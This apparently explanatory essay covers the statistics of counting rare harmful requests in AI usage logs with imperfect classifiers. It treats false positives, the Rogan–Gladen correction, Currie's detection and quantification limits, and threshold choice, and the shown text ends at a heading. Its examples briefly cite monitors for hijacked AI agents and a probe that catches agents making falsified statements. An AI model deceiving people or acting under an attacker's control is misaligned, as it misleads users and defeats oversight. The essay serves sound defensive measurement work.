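# Detection limits when a misuse classifier counts rare harmful requests

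## Counting harmful requests with an imperfect classifier

AI companies keep logs of what people ask their models to do. A small share of these requests are harmful, such as requests for working ransomware or the script of a romance scam. Nobody can read millions of conversations, so companies estimate the amount of misuse by counting how many logged items a classifier flags as harmful. The classifier is a program, now often another language model, that reads each item and either flags it or passes it. Classifiers also flag harmless items by mistake, and when harmful items are rare, these mistakes can outnumber the correct flags many times over. Chemists have the same problem when they measure a faint radioactive source against background radiation, and one of them, Lloyd Currie, worked out limits on what they can conclude from such measurements. Companies that count flags need a similar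 limit, the smallest rate of harmful use they can honestly report.

Small rates matter because so many people use these systems. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's users at 1.2 billion, and *Number of weekly ChatGPT users reaches 1.2 billion* (2026), from the Russian news agency Prime, reported this as a weekly figure. One in 100,000 of those users is 12,000 people.

Some published rates are far higher than that. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, used a language model to look for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and reports a screening rate of 7.35%. A modest number of false flags that has little effect on a count when the rate is several percent can outnumber the real cases when the rate is one in 100,000.

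### A log of one million requests

Suppose a log holds N = 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The *prevalence*, π, is the true share of requests that are harmful, here 0.0001, or one in 10,000. The company does not know π and wants to estimate it.

Two rates describe the classifier. Its *sensitivity*, s, is the share of harmful requests that it flags; take this to be 0.8. Its *false positive rate*, f, is the share of harmless requests that it flags, and 0.001 will do for that. (Medical writers usually give the specificity instead, which is 1 − f.) On average, the log then divides as follows:

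| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 998,920 | 1,000,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 out of 1,080, or 7.4%. *Accuracy* is the share of all items that the classifier gets right, here 99.90%. A classifier that never flags anything would have a higher accuracy, 99.99%, because it would miss all 100 harmful requests but get the other 999,900 right.

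Accuracy and precision both depend on the mix of items. On a test set in which half the items are harmful, the same classifier's precision rises to 99.9% and its accuracy falls to 90%. Neither figure is a good estimate of its performance on the log. Sensitivity and the false positive rate carry over better, because sensitivity is measured only on harmful items and the false positive rate only on harmless ones, so neither depends on the proportion of each.

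These error rates apply only to the unit they were measured on, though. A company may count harmful requests, conversations or users, and a classifier has different error rates for each. If a harmless user sends 100 requests and each has an independent 0.001 chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag is 9.5%. If every harmless user sent that many, a company that tried to find its 12,000 harmful users by listing everyone with a flagged request would have a false positive rate per user nearly a hundred times the rate it had measured per request.

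### Why most flags are false

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation that writes a million audit records a day, 20 of them from intrusions (two break-ins that leave ten records each). A detector that caught all 20 would still need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false alarm rate, a detector that caught only 70% of the intrusive records would lower the share of real alarms to 58%. With perfect detection but a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, the share would be about 2%, and Axelsson expected that the person on duty would by then have stopped paying attention.

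The "base-rate fallacy" of the title is the habit of judging a positive result by the quality of the test alone, and forgetting how rare the condition was to begin with. The arithmetic is easiest to see in odds:

true flags / false flags = [π / (1 − π)] × (s / f)

In the million-request log, the second factor is 0.8/0.001 = 800, so the classifier is 800 times as likely to flag a harmful request as a harmless one. But the log has 9,999 harmless requests for every harmful one, so the ratio of true to false flags is 800/9,999, or about one true flag for every 12.5 false ones.

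Recent detectors of other rare events do no better. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested programs that watch for AI agents under an attacker's control. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it gave a random attack a higher score than a random harmless case 88% of the time. With a threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, its precision was 7.6% when attacks were 2% of cases and 0.4% when they were 0.1%. Both figures follow from a ratio s/f of only about four. In *HALLMARK* (2026), an evaluation of tools that check citations, about 24 of every 25 entries that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms if 2% of entries are bad. According to the study, prevalence changes the tools' absolute precision but not their ranking by detection rate and false positive rate. A benchmark with many bad entries will therefore make every tool look better than it will be in use.

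For a count, as opposed to a single alarm, false positives and misses do damage of very different sizes. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. They work out the relative error of the raw flag rate, which in the symbols used here is approximately

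f/π − (1 − s + f)

Poor sensitivity enters through the second term, which is bounded because a classifier cannot miss more than all of the harmful items. The first term grows without bound as π shrinks. When prevalence and the false positive rate are both 0.1%, about half of all flags are false and the raw rate is nearly double the true rate. In the million-request log, f/π is 10 and the raw rate is almost eleven times the true rate. Pinterest therefore tunes its labeling prompts to keep false positives down, subject to a minimum for sensitivity.

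Dobi and colleagues report that when experts review their system's false positives, they typically find borderline material close to the policy line. A series inflated by false positives therefore still tracks unpleasant material. Dobi and colleagues still count these items as errors, and they are right to, because a published rate must measure what it is defined to measure.

### Correcting the count

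If false flags inflate the total in a predictable way, a company can subtract them. The πN harmful requests each have a chance s of a flag, and the (1 − π)N harmless ones each have a chance f. Adding the two gives

expected flags = N[πs + (1 − π)f] = N[f + π(s − f)]

The right-hand form is more useful because it separates out the *background count*, the N × f flags (here 1,000) expected from a log with no harmful requests. Each harmful request that replaces a harmless one adds s − f, or 0.799, expected flags, so 100 of them raise the expected total to 1,079.9.

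Write F for the number of flags the company actually observes, and solve for π:

estimated π = (F/N − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978). Epidemiologists had been using the share of positive tests as their estimate of a disease's prevalence, and Rogan and Gladen showed that this is a bad estimate. With 1,080 flags per million requests, the correction gives (0.00108 − 0.001)/0.799, or about 0.0001, which matches the true count of 100 harmful requests per million. The raw flag rate would have suggested 1,080.

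The same formula has since spread to language models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it when one model grades another's answers. The job site Indeed, in *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, used it to estimate the share of its poor job recommendations that it could fix with information it already had. The correction raised a language model's estimate from 56.4% to 66.6%, because at such a high share the model's misses outnumbered its false positives. For the misuse classifier, the two kinds of error cancel at a prevalence of f/(1 − s + f), about 0.5%. The raw count understates any prevalence above that and overstates any below it.

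As a rule of thumb, Pinterest applies the correction only when the estimated false positive rate is at least a tenth of the measured rate, and otherwise reports the uncorrected rate. In the million-request log, the false positive rate is over nine tenths of the measured rate, well above that threshold.

What the correction removes is bias, the part of the error that would survive if the company repeated the exercise on many similar logs and averaged the results. Any single estimate still misses, because the classifier's mistakes vary by chance. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors*, derived the size of this scatter for a population with a fixed number of true cases. Their formula has one term for the luck of the sample, which vanishes when everybody takes the test, and another for the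 test's own errors, which does not vanish. A company that runs its classifier over every request in the log is in that position. It has no sampling error left, and the standard error of its estimate is

√{[πs(1 − s) + (1 − π)f(1 − f)] / N} / (s − f)

In the example this comes to 40 requests per million, so the estimate of 100 has an approximate 95% interval of 22 to 178. Nearly all of the variation comes from the harmless requests, because the number of false flags has a standard deviation of about 32, compared with 4 for the number of true flags.

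When the log holds fewer harmful requests, random variation in the number of flags can make the estimate negative. With 20 harmful requests, the company should expect 1,016 flags, but about three times in ten it would see fewer than 1,000, and the formula would then give a prevalence below zero. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) lists this among the correction's main faults. The usual remedy is to report zero instead, as Ge and colleagues do. That is sensible for a single estimate, but it brings back some bias because it raises the estimates that fall below zero without lowering those that are too high. In one of their simulations, with a true prevalence of 10% and ten people tested, the adjusted estimates averaged 11.4%. A company that tracks a rare misuse week by week would do better to keep the negative values in its own records and include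 them when it averages the estimates.

Dividing by s − f can also cause trouble. When a classifier flags harmful and harmless items equally often, the divisor is zero. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the flag rate is then the same at every prevalence and so carries no information about it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can widen sharply as the two rates approach each other. For a misuse classifier with s = 0.8 and f = 0.001, the two rates are far apart, and the problem is instead in the numerator, where the flag rate of 0.00108 is nearly equal to the false positive rate of 0.00100. If the false positive rate were actually 0.00108, false positives would explain every flag in the log, even with no harmful requests.

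Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of how little can remain after the subtraction. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points after accounting for uncertainty in the test's error rates. The corrected figure is a better estimate than 5.3%, but it is also compatible with almost no infection.

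### Blocking, detecting and measuring

How much these errors matter depends on how the company uses the flags. It may use them to block harmful requests as they arrive, to find out whether a kind of misuse occurs at all, or to measure how common that misuse is.

Blocking is a decision about one request. At a precision of 7.4%, a company that blocks every flagged request refuses 12 or 13 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. This may be acceptable where the harm is grave, since only one in a thousand harmless requests is refused. But a flag with that precision would be a poor basis for closing someone's account. In both cases, the company can weigh acting against harmless users against letting harmful requests through without estimating the total number of harmful requests.

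Detection and measurement concern the log as a whole rather than individual requests. In *Analysis of Diagnostics (Part I)*, Patrone, Binder and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction for medical tests, separating how many people have a condition from which people have it. They argue that estimating the number doesn't require a classifier built to identify individuals, and that such a classifier is sometimes the wrong tool. Pinterest also keeps the two tasks separate. It takes no action against content or users based on the labels it uses to estimate prevalence.

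In the example, the company detects misuse from a surplus of 80 flags over the background count of 1,000. If the log held no harmful requests, chance would produce a surplus that large less than one time in a hundred. The company can therefore say with some confidence that the misuse occurs, even though it can be no more than 7.4% sure that any given flagged request is harmful.

The absence of a surplus is harder to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the defects. In one set of cases the model flagged nothing, and the study concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate. This holds for a kind of misuse on which nobody has measured the classifier's sensitivity, because the classifier might catch none of it. If the sensitivity is known, however,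 a flag rate near zero does limit how common the misuse can be. For example, zero flags in a million requests, from a classifier that catches one harmful request in five, would rule out a prevalence above about 15 per million with 95% confidence.

Measuring misuse requires more than detecting a surplus. The company can be fairly sure that its log contains some misuse, but its interval still runs from 22 to 178 harmful requests per million. With an eightfold range, it could hardly tell whether the problem had doubled since the previous month. Currie set separate limits for detection and measurement for this reason.

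## Currie's three limits, applied to a log

Currie worked at the US National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* (1968), he found that chemists used "detection limit" to mean many different things. He applied eight common definitions to the same task, counting a radioactive source for ten minutes with a detector that registers 10% of the decays, against a background of 20 counts per minute. The largest of the eight resulting limits was nearly 1,000 times the smallest, according to a later NIST account with the same title as the paper.

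Part of the trouble was that chemists used the same terms for the amount they could detect and the amount they could measure, which are very different quantities. Some of the methods for setting a limit also had no statistical justification, or a mistaken one. Currie's 1984 manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Lower Limit of Detection*, described several rival approaches. One chemist in the 1920s had picked a concentration by expert judgment. Another had used the ratio of signal to noise, which guards against false detections but ignores how often a real signal is missed. Today, a company that reports "no detectable misuse" creates the same confusion unless it defines "detectable".

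Currie replaced the single limit with three. The *critical level* is the count above which an analyst may say that something is present. The *detection limit* is the amount that must be present for the analyst to be fairly sure of noticing it, and the *quantification limit* is the amount needed to measure it well. Chemists have widely adopted the scheme, and *Limits of Detection and Quantification in Analytical Chemistry* (2019) calls it the internationally accepted scientific basis for such limits. The scheme also applies to a log of requests because false flags, like background counts, vary by chance around an average that the analyst can estimate.

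### Two kinds of wrong conclusion

The limits rest on hypothesis testing. The analyst assumes that the sample contains none of the substance, and rejects this assumption only if the observed count would be unlikely under it. For a log, the assumption is that no request is harmful. The company can then make a false detection, by reporting misuse in a log that has none, or fail to detect misuse that is there.

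A false detection is the wrong conclusion that a log contains harmful requests, whereas a false positive is a single harmless request that the classifier flags. A company that expects 1,000 false positives will not mistake them for evidence of harmful requests.

Currie set the risk of each wrong conclusion at 5%. In the 1984 manual he also considered methods that weigh how serious each error is, some of which also need a prior probability that the substance is present. He did not use them because laboratories seldom have those figures. The 5% is therefore a convention, and a company with good reason to worry more about one error than the other could choose different risks and adjust the formulas.

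### The critical level

If the million-request log contains nothing harmful, the company expects only the background count, B = 1,000 flags, but the actual number will vary. Each request has a small chance of being flagged, and if requests are flagged independently, the number of flags very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, which also describes counts of radioactive decays. Its variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation is √B, or about 32 flags.

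For a mean as large as 1,000, the Poisson distribution is close to the normal bell curve, and 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The *net count* is the number of observed flags minus B. In a harmless log it will exceed

critical level = 1.645√B

only 5% of the time. With B = 1,000 this is 52 net flags. A company that sees more than 1,052 flags may therefore say that some of the requests are harmful.

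A company needs to check that the flags are independent. If one harmless user sends the same odd request 50 times, the classifier may flag all 50, and such repeats make the total vary by more than √B. Radiation laboratories have a similar problem when their reagents contain varying traces of the substance being measured. MARLAP's *Detection and Quantification Capabilities* (2004), a chapter of a laboratory manual from several US agencies, advises them to confirm that the Poisson distribution fits before they rely on it. If it does not, they should measure several blanks, which are samples prepared in the same way but without the substance, and replace √B with the standard deviation of the results. About 20 blanks are enough for a good estimate. With only seven, the uncertainty in the standard deviation raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 1.943. A company could do the same with several logs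 that it knows to be harmless.

The 5% risk also applies to each decision separately. A company that checks its log for 20 unrelated kinds of misuse, none of which occurs, would get one false detection on average. To keep the chance of any false detection at 5%, it would have to raise the multiplier to about 2.80, which would raise the critical level for each kind from 52 to 89 net flags. Currie raised this point in 1984 after visiting nuclear plants and laboratories, where very few people had noticed it.

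### The detection limit

The critical level limits false detections, but it doesn't determine how much misuse a log must contain before the company will notice it. If harmful requests add 52 flags on average, which equals the critical level, the net count will fall below 52 in about half of such logs and the company will miss the misuse. To cut the misses to 5%, the expected net count must be 1.645 standard deviations above the critical level.

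The standard deviation is now a little larger than before, because the true flags vary by chance too. If L is the expected net count, the total number of flags has a mean of B + L and a standard deviation of √(B + L). The detection limit is the L that satisfies

L = 1.645√B + 1.645√(B + L)

Subtracting the first term on the right from both sides and squaring gives

L² − 3.29L√B + 2.71B = 2.71B + 2.71L

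where 2.71 is 1.645 squared. The 2.71B cancels, and dividing what remains by L leaves

detection limit = 2.71 + 3.29√B

With B = 1,000 this comes to 107 net flags.

If the true flags added no variation of their own, the detection limit would be exactly twice the critical level, or 3.29√B. Their variation adds the 2.71. This is only 2.5% of the limit at a background of 1,000, but its share grows as the background shrinks. Currie calculated that it exceeds a tenth of 3.29√B when B is below about 68, and exceeds 3.29√B itself when B is below 0.68.

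### The quantification limit

At the detection limit the company can be fairly sure of noticing the misuse, but its estimate of the amount is still poor. For the example log, an expected net count of 107 has a standard deviation of 33, a relative error of 31%. Currie's usual requirement for a measurement was 10%, meaning that the net count must be ten times its own standard deviation:

L = 10√(B + L)

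Squaring gives L² = 100B + 100L, a quadratic equation whose positive solution is

quantification limit = 50[1 + √(1 + B/25)]

With B = 1,000, this is 370 net flags. The total then averages 1,370 flags with a standard deviation of 37, a tenth of 370 as required.

If the background B is exactly zero, the critical level is also zero, and a single flag proves that there is some misuse. The formula above gives a detection limit of 2.71, but the normal curve is a bad approximation for such small numbers. The exact limit is 3.00, because a Poisson count with a mean of 3.00 is zero 5% of the time. (The earlier bound of 15 per million, from zero flags and a sensitivity of one in five, is this 3 divided by 0.2.) The quantification limit is still 100, because a count of 100 has a standard deviation of 10. Removing every false positive from the example log would therefore lower the detection limit from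 107 flags to 3, but the quantification limit only from 370 to 100.

These formulas treat the number of harmful requests as random, which is correct if the company wants the rate at which people generally misuse the model. If it only wants to know how many harmful requests this particular log contains, and has classified every request in it, that number is fixed. The standard error given earlier for a fully classified log applies to this narrower question. For the example log, the detection limit would then fall only slightly, to 105 net flags, and the quantification limit to about 326. A perfect classifier would count the harmful requests in the log without error, so the minimum of 100 flags would no longer apply. Currie's formulas are safer for a published rate, because most readers will assume it describes how people use the model in general rather than one month's records.

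### From flags to prevalence

A chemist converts counts into decays by dividing by the detector's efficiency. Currie's test measurement had a background of 200 counts over ten minutes. If the background rate is known exactly, the formula gives a detection limit of 49 counts. The detector registers one decay in ten, so this limit corresponds to about 490 decays.

For a log the divisor is s − f, as in the Rogan–Gladen correction, and dividing by N as well gives the limit as a prevalence:

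detection limit for π = [2.71 + 3.29√(N × f)] / [N(s − f)]

The quantification limit converts to harmful requests in the same way as the detection limit. In the example, s − f is 0.799, so the detection limit of 107 net flags corresponds to 134 harmful requests per million, and the quantification limit of 370 net flags corresponds to 463. If a company accepts a relative error of 25% instead of 10%, the quantification limit falls to about 169 harmful requests per million.

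The log in the example has 100 harmful requests, fewer than either limit. They produce a net count of about 80 on average, with a standard deviation of 33. The net count exceeds the critical level of 52 about 80% of the time, so the company will probably detect the misuse, but its chance of missing it is about one in five, and Currie's standard allows only one in twenty. The company cannot measure the amount of misuse to within 10%, because the relative error is about 41%.

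### When the background comes from a count

Everything so far assumes that the company knows the background count exactly. In practice it has to estimate the false positive rate. The most direct way is to measure a blank, as chemists do, by running the same classifier on a set of requests that the company knows are harmless.

Suppose that this set is as large as the log. Its flags will also have a mean of B and a variance of B. Subtracting one count from the other adds their variances, so in a harmless log the net count has a variance of 2B instead of B. The derivations otherwise go through unchanged, with 2B in place of B under the square roots:

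| | Background known exactly | Background from one equal run |
|---|---|---|
| Critical level | 1.645√B | 2.33√B |
| Detection limit | 2.71 + 3.29√B | 2.71 + 4.65√B |
| Quantification limit | 50[1 + √(1 + B/25)] | 50[1 + √(1 + 2B/25)] |
| Critical level, B = 1,000 | 52 net flags | 74 net flags |
| Detection limit, B = 1,000 | 107 net flags (134 harmful requests) | 150 net flags (188 harmful requests) |
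| Quantification limit, B = 1,000 | 370 net flags (463 harmful requests) | 500 net flags (626 harmful requests) |

Not knowing the background raises the critical level, and at that level the company would detect the 100 harmful requests in the example only about 55% of the time.

A larger set of harmless requests lowers the critical level. If the set is k times as large as the log, the variance of the net count in a harmless log is B(1 + 1/k). In one of MARLAP's worked examples, k = 2. A laboratory counts a blank for 6,000 seconds, gets 108 counts, and then counts its sample for 3,000 seconds. The expected background during the shorter run is 54 counts, the variance is 54 × 1.5 = 81, and the critical level is 1.645 × √81, or 14.8 counts.

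MARLAP treats the background as well known once the blank run is at least ten times as long as the sample run. At that ratio, the critical level is only 5% higher than it would be if the background were known exactly. For a log of a million requests, the blank would need ten million verified harmless requests that resemble the log closely enough to produce false flags at the same rate.

### Small counts

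The normal curve also fails when the background is small, as it may be for a new product with few users. For a log of 5,000 requests, the same classifier gives B = 5. The formula for a known background puts the critical level at 3.7 net flags, so nine flags would count as a detection. But a Poisson count with a mean of 5 reaches nine or more 6.8% of the time, which is above the intended 5%. The exact method adds up Poisson probabilities until the chance of a higher count is at most 5%. Here it requires ten flags, and the risk of a false detection is then 3.2% rather than exactly 5% because flags come in whole numbers.

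The error is much worse when the background comes from an equally small run. MARLAP gives the example of a blank that averages 0.693 counts. Half the time, such a blank yields no counts, so 2.33√B, calculated from the observed count, is also zero and any count in the sample passes as a detection. A sample with nothing in it also yields at least one count half the time, so a quarter of all such pairs produce a false detection, whatever risk the analyst meant to accept.

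For backgrounds that come from a run of similar length and average fewer than 100 counts, MARLAP recommends one of two corrected formulas and leans toward the one by James Stapleton of Michigan State University. He added a small constant to each count before taking square roots, which makes the result behave much more like a normal variable. With equal runs and b flags observed in the blank, his version is

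critical level = 1.35 + 2.33√(b + 0.4)

The corresponding detection limit is 5.41 + 4.65√B, in which the constant term is twice the usual one. If the blank averages five flags, this formula gives 15.8, close to the exact value of 15.9. The uncorrected formula gives 13.1.

The company can also use an exact test in this case. If neither set of requests contains anything harmful and the two are equally large, each flag is equally likely to have come from either set. The company can therefore treat the flags like tosses of a fair coin and calculate how uneven the split must be to count as a detection. With four flags in the blank, a detection takes nine flags in the log under the uncorrected formula, eleven under Stapleton's formula and twelve under the exact test. The exact test never exceeds the chosen risk of a false detection, but as a result it misses more real cases, and MARLAP considers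 it more complicated than routine work needs.

If the background is well known, the normal approximation remains accurate at lower counts. Currie recommended exact Poisson calculations for expected backgrounds below about five. *Revisiting Currie* (Hurtgen, Jerome and Woods, 2000) argued that greater computing power had made exact solutions easier to obtain, and a company that runs a language model over its logs certainly has enough computing power for them. At a background of 1,000, the corrections make almost no difference.

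### Comparing a result with the wrong limit

Analysts should use the critical level to decide whether a result is a detection. The detection limit is the true amount that a procedure can reliably find, and its definition already assumes that they decide this way. Many analysts instead compare their results with the detection limit and report anything lower as "not detected", which MARLAP calls incorrect.

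In the example, a typical net count is 80, which is a detection because it exceeds the critical level of 52. A company that mistakenly compared it with the detection limit of 107 would dismiss it. Over many such logs, the company would detect the 100 harmful requests only 21% of the time instead of 80%, while its risk of a false detection would fall from the intended 5% to well under 0.1%. Its stated detection limit would also be wrong. With 107 as the threshold, the company would miss a log with 134 harmful requests half the time, and a log would need about 204 for the company to be 95% sure of detecting them.

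Early editions of chemists' international handbook of terms encouraged this mistake by recommending three standard deviations of the background as the "limit of detection". Analysts used this one figure both to judge results and to describe what their methods could find. Currie (1995), in *Nomenclature in evaluation of analytical methods, including detection and quantification capabilities*, worked out that this gives a false detection only about 0.15% of the time but a 50% chance of missing a substance present at the supposed limit.

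The names of these limits can still cause confusion. MARLAP notes that the "method detection limit" in US rules on chemical pollutants serves as a critical level. Currie originally called the quantification limit the "determination limit", but by 1995 he advised against that name because other chemists were using it for all three quantities. Radiation laboratories that follow the current international standard call the critical level the "decision threshold", as does the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Determination and Interpretation of Characteristic Limits for Radioactivity Measurements*. A company that publishes a limit would help readers by printing the formula beside it.

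A log with 100 harmful requests will produce a result below the critical level one time in five, so such a result does not prove that a log has no harmful requests.

The detection limit is most useful before the measurement, when the company is deciding how much data it needs. To be 95% sure of detecting a prevalence of one in 10,000 with this classifier, the company would need a log of about 1.8 million requests. Measuring that prevalence to within 10% would take about 17 million. Both figures assume the company knows the false positive rate exactly. Currie's 1984 formulas allow for errors in the background that more counting does not reduce.

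The larger figure, the quantification limit, will often be the relevant one. MARLAP gives the example of radium in soil. Almost all soil contains some, so a laboratory testing whether a site is below a legal limit gains nothing by detecting it, and should choose its method by the quantification limit. The same goes for common kinds of misuse. Some of a chatbot's hundreds of millions of users have undoubtedly asked it for a romance scam script, so the company needs to find out how many have and whether the number is rising.

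## Why the most accurate classifier may not count best

In a large log, the constant 2.71 in the formula for the detection limit hardly matters. For any useful classifier, f is also tiny compared with s. What remains is

detection limit for π ≈ (3.29 / √N) × (√f / s)

The first factor depends only on the log and the second, √f/s, only on the classifier, so a company choosing a classifier to count with should pick the one with the smallest √f/s. Halving the sensitivity s halves the number of true flags and doubles the detection limit. The limit grows only with the square root of the false positive rate f, because only the random variation in false flags remains after the subtraction. Even so, f usually affects the limit more in practice, because sensitivity can't rise above 1, while one classifier's false positive rate can easily be a hundred times another's.

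Accuracy combines the same two rates differently. On a log, it equals πs + (1 − π)(1 − f), which is almost exactly 1 − f when harmful requests are rare, so sensitivity barely affects it. On a balanced test set, where half the items are harmful, accuracy is (s + 1 − f)/2, so raising sensitivity by one percentage point improves it exactly as much as lowering the false positive rate by one point.

Two hypothetical classifiers show how much these measures can differ. A company runs both on a log of one billion requests and knows each one's false positive rate exactly.

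| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| False positive rate | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Accuracy on a balanced test set | 97.5% | 65.0% |
| √f/s | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| Background count | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Detection limit | 3.5 per million | 1.1 per million |
| Quantification limit | 10.6 per million | 3.5 per million |

B can detect a lower prevalence than A, even though it misses 70% of harmful requests on the balanced test. Suppose the true prevalence is two per million, or 2,000 harmful requests in the log. A correctly flags about 1,900 of them, but its number of false flags has a standard deviation of about 1,000, so the true flags amount to less than two standard deviations. B correctly flags only about 600, but its number of false flags has a standard deviation of about 100, so the true flags amount to about six. A would need a log ten times as large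 to reach B's detection limit.

B's advantage depends on having a large background to remove. On a log of only 10,000 requests, exact Poisson calculations give a detection limit of about 14 harmful requests for A and 15.5 for B. A keeps its advantage on larger logs for quantification than for detection, with the lower quantification limit on any log of fewer than about 800,000 requests. Even with no background, a relative error of 10% requires 100 true flags, and B needs 333 harmful requests to produce them, while A needs only 105.

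Gamma-ray astronomers have used the same rule for years. Their telescopes record flashes of light that gamma rays cause in the atmosphere, along with far more flashes from other cosmic rays. They rate a method of separating the two by its "quality factor", the share of gamma rays it keeps divided by the square root of the share of background it keeps, or s/√f in the symbols used here. In *Event types in H.E.S.S*, Lang, Unbehaun and colleagues (2025) set the selection rule for a group of telescopes in Namibia by maximizing this factor separately in each energy range. The resulting rules are stricter and discard some real gamma rays, but the telescopes are no less sensitive to faint sources. *Event reconstruction techniques for the wide-angle air Cherenkov detector HiSCORE* (2013) notes that the rule no longer applies at energies where the background almost disappears. The number of gamma rays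 then limits the measurement, so astronomers should keep as many as they can.

### Hagen's search over thresholds

In *Reduction of detection limit and quantification uncertainty due to interferent*, Hagen, Jarman and colleagues (2022) studied what they call a *classifier-based counting experiment*. A detector records events one at a time, and a classifier scores each event between 0 and 1 for how much it resembles the signal. The analyst counts the events that score above a threshold, then corrects the count for the classifier's known errors. Researchers often judge such classifiers by accuracy, and Hagen and colleagues tested whether the threshold with the highest accuracy also gives the best count.

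Hagen and colleagues' first data came from a crystal that gives off light when a neutron or a photon hits it. The two produce electrical pulses of slightly different shapes, and photons often interfere with neutron detection. A small neural network scored each pulse using its total size and the share of it that arrived late. No source emits only neutrons, so they labeled the pulses with a separate analysis of pulse shape, which they believe was over 99% accurate.

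They then calculated the detection limit at thresholds across the whole range of scores, using Stapleton's formula for the critical level. The limit was poor at both ends of the range, because a very high threshold excluded almost all the neutrons and a very low one let in too many photons. When photons were 10,000 times as common as neutrons, the most accurate threshold gave a detection limit twice as high as the best threshold did. A boundary drawn by eye around the neutron pulses did about as badly.

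A factor of two in the detection limit matters because the limit falls only with the square root of the amount of data. A company that doubled its limit by choosing the wrong threshold would need four times as many requests to compensate. Changing the threshold takes almost no work by comparison, since the classifier has already computed the scores.

Choosing a better training objective may not be enough either. Training is generally meant to increase mutual information, which measures how much a classifier's decisions reveal about the true labels. In *Improvement of Nuclide Detection through Graph Spectroscopic Analysis Framework*, Rodríguez Fernández, Svinth and Hagen (2025) found combinations of error rates at which increasing mutual information makes the detection limit worse. They found this numerically and could not prove it analytically, but it is a reason to calculate the detection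 limit itself after training.

### Where to put the threshold

A simple model shows why accuracy can suggest the wrong threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and those of harmful requests follow the same curve shifted up by 3. (These scores can take any value, unlike Hagen's.) For a log of one million requests, the formulas give:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Accuracy on a balanced test set | Detection limit (harmful requests) |
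|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 93.3% | 985 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.13% | 74.9% | 248 |
| 4.25 | 10.6% | 0.0011% | 55.3% | 127 |
| 5 | 2.3% | 0.00003% | 51.1% | 197 |

Accuracy on a balanced test set is highest at a threshold of 1.5, halfway between the two curves, but the detection limit there is almost eight times its lowest value. The limit is lowest near 4.25, where the classifier misses nine in ten harmful requests. Above that, the limit rises again because raising the threshold removes few additional false flags but still loses true ones.

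Computer scientists who estimate proportions with classifiers have long used other rules. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) lists several that George Forman proposed. His MAX rule picks the threshold with the largest s − f, which also maximizes accuracy on a balanced test set. In the example, it would choose 1.5. Another rule, T50, picks the threshold at which sensitivity is about 50%, and it would give a limit only a quarter as high. A third takes the median of the estimates from every threshold. MAX is a reasonable choice when the two groups are about equally common, but a poor one for rare misuse.

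Patrone and Kearsley (2022), in *Minimizing Uncertainty in Prevalence Estimates*, treat the choice as an optimization problem for medical tests. If an analyst counts the results in some chosen region, and a share Q of all samples falls in it, the variance of the estimated prevalence is proportional to

Q(1 − Q) / (s − f)²

where s and f are the shares of positive and negative samples that fall there. They prove that the best region takes in the results most typical of positive samples relative to negative ones, down to some cutoff. In general the best cutoff depends on the prevalence, which is what the analyst is trying to find, so they suggest starting from a guess and updating it. For a rare condition this difficulty nearly disappears. Q is then almost equal to f, and the square root of the expression becomes √f/s.

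The formula also gives a test for any proposed change. When the background is large, lowering the threshold improves the detection limit if the percentage gain in true flags is more than half the percentage gain in false flags. For example, a change that produces 20% more false flags is worth making only if it also produces at least about 10% more true flags.

Real classifiers vary in how they respond to a stricter threshold. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe the Iris Cyber Probe, which they built for the AI company Reflection to detect help with cyberattacks. A *probe* is a small program that reads a language model's internal activity while the model works. At the looser of two settings, the probe flagged 94.1% of harmful sessions and 5.44% of harmless ones. At the stricter setting, it flagged 80.2% and 0.98%.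 Accuracy on a balanced test set would fall from 94.3% to 89.6% at the stricter setting, but √f/s falls from 0.25 to 0.12, which halves the detection limit.

*AgentDecept* (2026), a study of deceptive behavior in AI agents, gives a case where a stricter threshold is worse. Its probe for falsified statements caught 56.8% of cases at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. Halving the false positive rate removed two thirds of the true flags, and √f/s more than doubled. A company therefore has to calculate √f/s at many thresholds for its own classifier.

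### Leaving out uncertain items

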